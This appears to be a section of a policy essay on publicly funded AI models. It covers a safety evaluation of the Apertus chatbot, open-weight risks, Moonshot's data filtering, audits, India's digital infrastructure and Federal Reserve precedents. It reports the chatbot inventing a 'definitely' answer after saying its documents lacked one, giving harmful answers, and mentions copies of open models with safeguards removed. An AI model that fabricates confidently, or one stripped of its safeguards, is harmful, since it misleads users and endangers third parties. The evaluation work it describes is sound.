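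The most detailed outside test comes from the United Nations' computing center. In *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment*, Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues (2026) examined a chatbot that uses Apertus to answer questions from World Bank documents. They compared it with an otherwise identical chatbot that used GPT-5, which OpenAI had released a month before Apertus. The test is not fully independent, because three of the paper's six authors work or study at EPFL, but the results are unfavorable to Apertus.

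| Measure | Apertus chatbot | GPT-5 chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench (second judge) | 12.8% | 0.3% |
| Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Declined off-topic questions | 35.0% | 86.5% |
| Declined questions the documents could not answer | 22.6% | 72.2% |
| Correct answers, one fact from one document | 69.0% | 84.7% |
| Correct answers, mostly combining several passages | 58.5% | 85.7% |
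| Accepted a false claim in the question | 92.7% | 81.8% |

HarmBench's official grading program flagged seven of Apertus's 320 answers as harmful, or 2.2 percent. But it failed to process nearly half of the answers because they were too long, and the 2.2 percent figure in effect counts those as harmless. A second AI judge, which could process all 320, rated 12.8 percent harmful.

The chatbot's safeguards may have helped much less than Dandapani and colleagues' comparison suggests. They describe 2.2 percent as a large improvement on the 31.9 percent that the Apertus team published, but the team's figure includes jailbreaks. Its rate for direct requests, which are closer to what the UN center tested, was 10.3 percent.

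For an ordinary user, the bigger danger is probably confident mistakes. When asked about a character in a British sitcom, the Apertus chatbot said its documents did not contain the name, then answered that it was "definitely" Martin Plimpington, which it had made up. In another answer, it attributed real World Bank figures to the wrong African countries. The published charter says the model should admit when it does not know something, but the model does not always follow it.

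### Why lower prices do not reward safety

Advocates might hope that competition from a public model would push companies to become safer. The earlier pricing example suggests that it would not do so by itself. A private company sells a model of quality 1, and a public body offers a free model of quality s. Suppose the company adds a safety feature that users can see and value, which raises its model's quality to 1 + a. A user who values quality at v gains v × (1 + a) − p by buying the private model and v × s by using the public one. She therefore buys if

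v ≥ p / (1 + a − s).

As before, the company's best price is half of the quality gap, or (1 + a − s) / 2, and half of the users buy at that price. Its revenue is

(1 + a − s) / 4.

Without the feature, revenue would be (1 − s) / 4, so the feature adds a / 4 whatever the quality of the public model. The gain is the same when there is no public model (s = 0). The table shows revenue when a is 0.2.

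| Free public model | Revenue without the feature | Revenue with the feature | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Quality 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

With or without the public model, the company adds the feature if it costs 0.03, which raises profit by 0.02, and leaves it out if it costs 0.07. The public model makes users better off by lowering the price, but it doesn't change the decision about safety.

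This result assumes that there is one private company, that its model is better than the public one, and that the public model does not improve in response. It also assumes that the feature costs the same however many people use it, and that users who care more about quality in general also care more about safety.

The most doubtful assumption is that users can see the feature. Suppose they notice only half of its value. The company then gains 0.025 from a feature that costs 0.03, so it leaves the feature out. A public model could teach people what to look for. If users then saw the feature's full value, the gain would return to 0.05 and the company would add it.

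Some users care how a model was made. Samuel Hufschmid, an editor at Bajour, a Basel news outlet that uses Apertus, says that with this model "we know what we're building on". But Apertus has far fewer downloads than Llama, whose training data are secret, so most developers evidently care more about other things.

Informing users better would not reduce harms to other people. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers does not value a model that refuses to help, and the hospital's patients do not choose the model. A feature that prevents such an attack may even make the model worse for paying customers, for example if it also blocks legitimate security work.

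In that case, a public model could make safety harder to afford. Suppose a precaution lowers the private model's quality by 0.2. With no public model, revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.20. With a free public model of quality 0.8, it falls from 0.05 to zero. If a rule imposed the same precaution on both models, and the public model's quality also fell by 0.2, the quality gap and the company's revenue would stay the same, but users would get lower quality. This is a strong reason to require such precautions by law instead of relying on a public model's example, and it fits the racing argument, in which no developer wants to be cautious alone.

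### Open models can't be recalled

Openness makes a public model easier to check. Anyone can search Apertus's training data for propaganda or private information, or look inside the model for the cause of a mistake. But people can also retrain a downloaded copy to answer harmful requests, and some already share versions of open models with the safeguards removed.

A developer also can't take back a downloaded model. Anthropic could disable two closed models for every customer on the day of the US government's June order. If Apertus turned out to have a dangerous ability, the Swiss team could release a safer version and ask people to delete the old one, but it couldn't make them do so. Requests to delete personal data raise the same problem. EPFL and its partners promise a regularly updated file that users can apply to filter the model's answers, but the filter works only if the person running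 the model uses it.

Tan and colleagues concede that open models are often less safe than closed ones. To address this, they propose that public institutions pay for a model's whole life, including testing and monitoring after its release. They also argue that outsiders can't properly verify a company's safety claims without access to its training data and methods.

More money would probably make the official version of a public model safer, especially if a public body also ran it, but it would not stop a criminal from removing the safeguards from a downloaded copy. The foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) warns that requiring every component to be open may increase misuse and so conflict with the public interest.

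The risk of releasing a public model's weights depends on what the model can do. Before releasing Apertus, its developers asked it about making weapons from household materials and about military tactics, and judged the remaining risk acceptable. That judgment is plausible for a model well behind the frontier. But a public model that could compete with the best private ones, as some advocates want, would have to be much more capable, and releasing its weights would be much more dangerous. A public body could keep the weights closed and let only approved researchers inspect them, but then people could no longer run the model outside that body's control.

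### Moonshot's weaker hacker

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training before releasing the model. In October 2026, Moonshot, a private Chinese company, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model close to the frontier. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that removing cyberattack material from training lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Moonshot said it would release the weights by November 4.

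This is similar to how the Apertus team filtered its data, and it has the same advantage. Training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge inside it, where retraining can bring it out. If the model never learned something, an attacker has to teach it, which takes more skill and better data.

But the cut removed only about a sixth of the model's improvement over its predecessor, Kimi K3, which scored 33 percent on the same test. The new model is still far better at hacking. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls Moonshot's account of how it measured and reduced these skills frank and unusual for a product launch, but notes that nobody outside the company could check the numbers until it released the weights.

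There is no sign that a public model influenced Moonshot's decision to limit the hacking ability of its new Kimi model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) connects the decision to growing fears that AI will make cyberattacks worse. Public testing may have contributed, since British and American government institutes had jointly tested Kimi K3, partly by measuring how far it could turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was less capable than the leading American models but better than earlier open-weight ones, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

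The order of events doesn't show that this test changed Moonshot's mind. Still, the institutes examined a leading private model without building one of their own, and measured a danger that Apertus is probably too weak to pose. This strengthens the case for funding public testing first.

### What public money could require

Public funders could use their money to make developers accept deeper audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the four-level audit scale that Tan and colleagues cite. The levels differ mainly in how much an auditor has to take on trust. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which outside experts test particular systems but rely heavily on information from the company. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole, including its security and how it uses AI internally. At level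 4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They say levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. This undercuts Tan and colleagues' suggestion that public AI could make those levels a normal expectation, since nobody yet knows how to do a level 4 audit of any model, including a government's.

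But a funder could already set some useful conditions. For example, a government that gives a company 5 million GPU-hours on a public supercomputer could write a contract requiring the company to show auditors its training records and save copies of the model at each stage. Saved copies would matter because, as Tan and colleagues point out, outside researchers often can't tell whether the version they test is the one the public uses. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend linking renewed funding to regular reports on results, so that a project could not pass one review and then neglect safety.

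These conditions would cover companies that need public computers, such as the developer of Britain's Lumen Sovereign. They would not cover OpenAI or Anthropic unless those companies wanted public funding. Government contracts could also impose conditions on those two companies. Brundage and colleagues want purchasing rules to require audits, especially for systems used in health care and defense. An agency could set such a rule without a public model, but the rule would be easier to enforce if the agency had another supplier.

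A public model could be more useful for developing audit methods. Its developers have few trade secrets to protect, so they could let auditors try new methods and publish the failures. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to host early trials of levels 3 and 4, but a public laboratory could start sooner. Auditors could not practice the hardest part of the job there, which is catching a company that has a lot of money at stake and something to hide.

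## How far the payment and identity evidence applies to AI

Much of the evidence for and against a public AI model comes from Pix, UPI and Aadhaar, which perform narrower and more stable tasks than a chatbot does. Their dangers probably apply to AI more than their benefits do, because Pix and UPI spread largely for reasons that don't apply to AI models, and the conditions that caused most of the harm from Aadhaar are also present with AI.

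| Feature | Payment and identity systems | AI models | Effect on the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from other users | Each new member is one more person to pay | Small, apart from what a developer learns from users | Weakens the hope that a public model would spread like Pix |
| Pace of change | The core job stays the same for years | A model falls behind within months | Weakens the hope of a lasting benefit from one investment |
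| Compulsion | A regulator can make banks join | Rival developers have no shared network to join | Weakens it further |
| Checking the result | The money arrives or it doesn't | A wrong answer can look right | Weakens claims about quality, strengthens fears of hidden interference |
| Cost of one more use | Almost nothing | Computing power for every answer | Weakens the case for a free service |
| Who suffers from errors | Individuals, who lose wages or rations | Individuals, who get bad advice or a wrongful refusal | Strengthens the warnings |
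| The state as a user | It pays benefits and collects taxes | It answers citizens and helps decide their claims | Strengthens the warnings |

### Why the benefits carry over less well

Brazil could start Pix's growth by requiring large institutions to join. ORF Middle East, a think tank, credits this rule with creating network effects immediately. A government could also require every phone maker to install a public chatbot, but that would not improve the chatbot's answers, and most people would probably go back to whichever chatbot they preferred.

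The weak network effect does, however, let a public AI model succeed on a small scale. A payment system with 10,000 scattered users is nearly worthless, while a Romansh translator with 10,000 users can be as good as one with ten million. The weak network effect also makes a public model less likely to become a monopoly that people can't leave.

AI models become outdated much faster than payment systems. India still uses the payment system it launched in 2016, with additions. ORF Middle East reports that the cost of training the most advanced language models has been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a public body trying to match the leaders would need about 14 times as much money after three years (2.4 × 2.4 × 2.4 ≈ 13.8). Pix is good evidence that a state can build a system once and maintain it, but a public AI model would have to be rebuilt repeatedly to keep up, and Pix is only weak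 evidence that a state can do that.

Running costs also differ, because every AI answer uses computing power. A popular free model would therefore run up a bill that a popular free payment system would not. Mondato's *How DPI Determines the Shape of Sovereign AI*, a consultancy article, argues that digital public infrastructure gets more efficient as it grows, while AI infrastructure only gets more expensive. That is too strong, since the price of an answer of a given quality has been falling quickly.

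Mondato also points out that payment and identity systems do predictable tasks that officials can audit and defend in court, while an AI model's output is probabilistic. A central bank can count yesterday's failed payments, but nobody can do the same for a chatbot's wrong answers. This makes it harder to judge a public model's quality and to catch abuse. A customer notices within seconds if an operator blocks a payment, but most users would never notice if a ministry made a chatbot's answers slightly more favorable to the government. The evidence from payment systems therefore probably understates the danger of manipulation.

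### Why the warnings carry over better

Fingerprint checks in Jharkhand caused some legitimate recipients to lose their food rations. AI has already caused a similar failure in a Brazilian social security app, which wrongly rejected claims, according to Mondato. In India, people with little digital experience sometimes accidentally reveal personal information when they use Bhashini, the government's AI translation system. In both countries, the people using these systems bear the harm from mistakes, although the agency gets the savings.

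The danger in these cases comes from the state's use of the system and from the lack of any way around it. Aadhaar did the most damage where people had to pass an identity check to get food. The comparison is therefore strong for a model that decides claims and much weaker for a public chatbot that people are free to ignore. The cases are not really arguments against publicly built models, because an agency could reject the same claims with a private model and leave claimants no better off.

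### The call for a "UPI moment" in AI

Indians make the comparison with payments most often. In Policy Circle's *Public AI infrastructure can give India its next UPI moment*, Chidambaran Iyer of the Centre for Development Studies proposes a publicly funded Indian model that private firms would adapt to particular industries, languages and regions. Iyer expects the model to widen access, lower costs and weaken the dominant companies.

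Iyer cites a telephone switch as a precedent alongside UPI. In the 1980s, the state laboratory C-DOT designed a cheap switch that could survive rural conditions. Several Indian manufacturers then produced it, and competition among them brought prices down. The switch is a better comparison than UPI because C-DOT made a product rather than a network, and publishing a model's parameters is a bit like sharing the design of a switch. But a rural telephone exchange does not need a new design every year, and Iyer acknowledges that a public model would need repeated training runs and would depend on foreign chips.

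Other Indian proposals would leave most of the model-building to others. Civilsdaily's *The next DPI*, a summary for civil service exam candidates, describes a plan for a "Unified Intelligence Interface" through which any application could call any model, public or private. The plan concedes that India can't outspend the big companies on training, and aims instead to make models cheap to run. In February 2026, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, promised a similar common structure for many models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *After UPI Success, India Plans Public Digital Infrastructure for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Nandan Nilekani, who led the creation of Aadhaar, also wants lower running costs and open networks like UPI (New Kerala's *Cheaper AI inference and open architectures essential for mass adoption*).

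The plan's model for a price crash is mobile data, whose price fell from about $4 a gigabyte in September 2016 to less than 30 cents by 2019. But a private company, Reliance Jio, caused that fall by building a national network and charging very little for it, so the example is better evidence about rich new competitors than about states. Civilsdaily adds that today's AI giants could subsidize their prices to levels far below what India's public computers could match, and that constant retraining might make any price crash short-lived.

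Critics such as ICLE doubt that Pix and UPI are successes worth copying in the first place. If these payment systems resembled AI more closely, that would strengthen the critics' case for leaving models to private firms.

### Which layer most resembles a payment system

*Digital Public Infrastructure*, a background paper for the World Bank by Sankritik and Shetty, describes successful systems as hourglasses, with a few shared standards at the narrow waist, many applications above and many technologies below. A trained model is a poor fit for the waist because it is large, expensive and soon out of date. Other parts of the AI supply chain might fit better.

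| Layer | Gains from more members | Lasts for years | A regulator could require it | Easy to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Little | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Serving of models | Little | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Shared tests | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Switching between providers | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| Identity for AI agents | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |

India has done more on computing power than on any other layer. ThePrint describes India's Open Cloud Compute project as a way to share computers without central control. Civilsdaily reports that a separate program lets approved start-ups and researchers rent AI chips for about 65 rupees ($0.70) an hour. That is far below the commercial price of $6 to $10 used to value Apertus's computing, though the chips may not be comparable. Unlike a payment system, the program requires officials to ration access,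 because nobody else can use a chip while one start-up is using it. Iyer worries that officials will spread the cheap hours thinly over "subsidy-seeking projects".

Serving models has the same problem. In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) expect companies to restrict free access as energy and network capacity run short. They propose a legal right to AI, and "AI Delivery Networks" that would spread the work over many smaller computers instead of a few huge data centers. These networks might use resources more efficiently, but somebody would still have to pay for each answer.

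Shared tests look more like a payment standard, since a score means more when every developer uses the same test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund tests of frontier models as they fund measurement standards, and that the law should insulate the testers from the companies they test. However, the tests would need constant replacement as models become too capable for them.

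A common interface for switching between providers would have a clearer benefit. Suppose a company pays $10,000 a month for one model and a rival offers another for $8,000. Switching would cost $12,000 for rewriting the company's software and $12,000 for testing the new model's answers, which the company would take a year to recover from the monthly savings. If both suppliers used the same interface, the company wouldn't need to rewrite its software and would recover its costs in six months. It would still have to do the testing because two models rarely give the same answers, whereas a payment of 300 rupees is the same whichever app sends it.

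An interface of this kind could also create a new bottleneck, because whoever ran it might decide which models to admit. CASI, a center for the study of India at the University of Pennsylvania, asks whether public systems that promote competition can end up as monopolies over infrastructure. Two apps dominate UPI, which suggests that a shared payment system doesn't necessarily prevent concentration among the apps that use it.

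The payment and identity evidence applies most closely to identity for AI agents. NPCI, UPI's operator, has been developing a Unified Agentic Protocol that would register agents and check what their owners have allowed them to do. According to *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026), the protocol would build on two existing tools. One lets a customer delegate payments to somebody else, and the other sets money aside for several future purchases, currently up to about $105 for 90 days. If an agent tried to spend $120 on groceries, the bank could refuse without knowing how the agent worked.

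NPCI's system would check yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is on the register and whether the purchase is within its limit, but it could not check whether the agent had bought the right groceries. Each shop and bank that joined would make the system more useful to the others. It would also compete with private standards from Visa, Mastercard, Google and the Indian company Pine Labs.

The payment evidence applies best to the layers that would do the least to achieve what advocates want from a public model. An agent register, for example, would not give anyone a cheap chatbot or reduce the big developers' share of the model market.

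### Keeping the operator apart from the regulator

A public operator at any layer needs limits on its power, and these are easier to remove if they exist only as policy, not law. *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home* (Rajkotwala and Jadhav, 2026) reports that India has signed agreements on digital public infrastructure with at least 24 countries, although no Indian statute defines it or the safeguards it needs.

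The agent protocol shows that a separate regulator can stop a launch. If NPCI had also been the regulator, nobody else could have stopped this one. NPCI planned to launch the protocol at a Mumbai conference on September 10, 2026. Late the evening before, the payments industry learned that the launch was off, because NPCI was still waiting for the central bank's clearance (Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026)). The outstanding concerns included who would be liable if an agent went rogue.

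The US Federal Reserve manages a similar conflict inside one institution. Its Board of Governors writes rules for payment companies, while its 12 regional Reserve Banks run services that compete with them. GAO's *Payment Services* (2016) found that most of the 24 market participants asked about this separation of roles had no concerns. Some were banks that the Fed supervises, so they may have been reluctant to complain. However, an earlier GAO review also found no evidence of inadequate separation.

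The Fed's written procedure probably helps. Under Federal Reserve Board's *The Federal Reserve in the Payments System* (1984), a policy it has since revised, the Board has to ask four things about a change that might hurt competitors:

1. Would it directly and materially harm their ability to compete?
2. Does the harm come from the Fed's special legal powers, or from a dominance those powers created?
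3. Could the Fed reach the same goal with less harm?
4. If not, are the benefits large enough to go ahead anyway?

Brazil's central bank would have had to answer the third question before suspending WhatsApp payments. It might, for example, have let the service start on the condition that any bank could join. The weakness is that the Board assesses its own decisions, so a determined central bank could act first and fill in the answers afterward.

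Separating the AI model's operator from the AI regulator does not work if both answer to the same minister, even if they have separate offices.

### Making a public service pay its way

The Monetary Control Act of 1980 requires FedNow and the Fed's other payment services to recover their costs over the long run. The Fed must also charge enough to cover the taxes a private company would pay and the profit it would need to earn, so that it can't undercut rivals just because it is exempt from both. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Bank Services* (2025), the Fed's established services recovered 103.5 percent of their costs, including the target profit, from 2015 through 2024.

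Private competitors survived under this rule. GAO found that since the mid-2000s many customers had paid lower prices, while competitors' overall market share had grown. This is some of the best evidence that a public operator can compete without driving out its rivals. It isn't conclusive, because the Fed's only competitor in wire transfers and small electronic payments told GAO that private operators find it hard to stay viable in the long term.

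FedNow shows how loosely the cost-recovery rule can be applied. The Fed does not expect the service to recover its costs within the usual ten years. FedNow carried 5.14 million payments in the first eight months of 2025. At 4.5 cents each, they would have brought in about $231,000, while operating expenses for the same period were roughly $157 million. Banks pay no participation fee and get their first 2,500 payments each month free. To cover the $230.3 million that the Fed expects to spend in 2026, FedNow would need about 5.1 billion payments that year at 4.5 cents each.

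Recovering costs over the long run may be reasonable for a network that will last for decades, but AI models become obsolete much sooner. Suppose a public model costs $100 million to train and has a million paying users. Recovering that cost over ten years would require $10 a year from each user. If the model is obsolete after two years, it would require $50 a year. An operator allowed to promise recovery "over the long run" could keep replacing one unprofitable model with another and never have to recover its costs, so a cost-recovery law for AI would need to set a deadline for each model.

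The accounts can also mislead. GAO found that nobody outside the Fed had evaluated its cost accounting in detail since the 1980s. American Action Forum's *How The Federal Reserve's Automated Clearing House Informs The Fed's Proposed Real-Time* (2019) objects that prices fell for 20 years without anyone identifying matching savings, and suggests that the Fed may have been undercutting private firms.

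A service can also recover its costs and still be a bad idea. The Minneapolis Fed notes that cost recovery doesn't measure burdens on a central bank's other work. It also wouldn't measure an AI model's safety, and an operator under pressure to break even might save money by testing less.

### Charters, rival public models, audits and exits

An arm's-length charter gives a public body its own legal existence and board, so that ministers can't run it day to day. The Reserve Banks have federal charters and boards of directors, but their member banks own the shares, so they are better protected from politicians than from bankers. The BBC is a closer comparison for AI because it also deals in information and opinion. Its royal charter protects its editorial independence, but the British government sets the license fee that pays for most of its work. A government that can't directly control a public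 model's output may be able to get much the same result by threatening the model's budget.

Several public models from different countries would be harder for any one government to control, since a minister in Madrid has no authority over a model from Zurich. The Public AI Inference Utility already offers people models from more than one country. But Europe spread its computing power across so many language projects that each had too little, and models trained on the same web text can share the same propaganda. Having several models would offer little protection if they were all weak and had the same bias.

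The Fed's experience shows the limits of outside audits. GAO reviewed the Fed's methods in 2016 but did not test its cost controls in detail, so it recommended a periodic external audit to test them. Auditors of an AI model could make the same mistake if they checked that its developers had a safety policy but not what the model did.

FedNow is a precedent for the right to leave, since American banks can drop it for a private network. Users of an open model have an even stronger right to leave, because they can keep a copy of the model. Users can't copy most of India's public systems, because the software remains largely closed (SFLC.in's *DPI*). For someone claiming a pension, though, leaving the chatbot means talking to a person or sending a form. If the agency closes its counters to save money, claimants will still have the legal right to leave but little practical way to use it.

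### A university model with a separate board

These safeguards can be combined. Suppose two public universities train an open model on a national supercomputer, much as the Swiss did with Apertus. Parliament creates a separate board whose members serve fixed, overlapping terms. The board sets the model's purpose and rules of conduct, hires outside testers and can block a release, but it can't order changes to particular answers. A non-profit and several companies host the model. Any agency that uses the model must give people another way to get the same service.

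The board could start with the Fed's tests for a new service, which require cost recovery, a clear public benefit and a need that other providers alone can't be expected to meet. A general chatbot would probably fail the last test, since many are already available. Romansh translation might pass, and so might a model whose training data outsiders can inspect.

Recovering the full cost from users would be difficult. At the commercial prices above, the roughly 2 million GPU-hours used for Apertus 1.5 would cost $12 million to $20 million. A yearly update on that scale would cost $12 to $20 per user with a million users, or $600 to $1,000 per user with 20,000. A sensible compromise would be to fund training as research and have the hosting service cover its own costs. Private hosts could then compete on equal terms, because they would also get the model for free. A company that had trained its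 own model could still complain, with some justification, that the state had paid for its rival's.

Suppose a minister wants the model to play down a scandal. The minister has no authority over the universities' training data, and the board cannot change an answer. If somebody gives in anyway, the altered data are public, and people can compare them with copies of the old version. But somebody has to look, and a small change in trillions of words is easy to miss. The minister could also wait for the next budget or appoint friendlier board members as terms expired.

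If the outside testers found that a new version could help people make weapons, the board could stop the release. That would be an advantage over Apertus, whose developers judged the risk themselves. The board could not recall a model after its release, and it would have no power to slow a race between private developers.

The model could give agencies an alternative when a supplier raised its prices, at least for translation and answering questions from official documents. It would do little to hold down prices for everyone else unless it beat the best free models, which is unlikely on a university budget.

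A board appointed by parliament would make the model answerable to the public, but it would also involve the universities more in politics, from which Apertus's scientists have kept their distance. If parliament later lost interest and stopped the grant, anyone could keep running the last version, but within a year or two it would be useful mainly for jobs it already did well.
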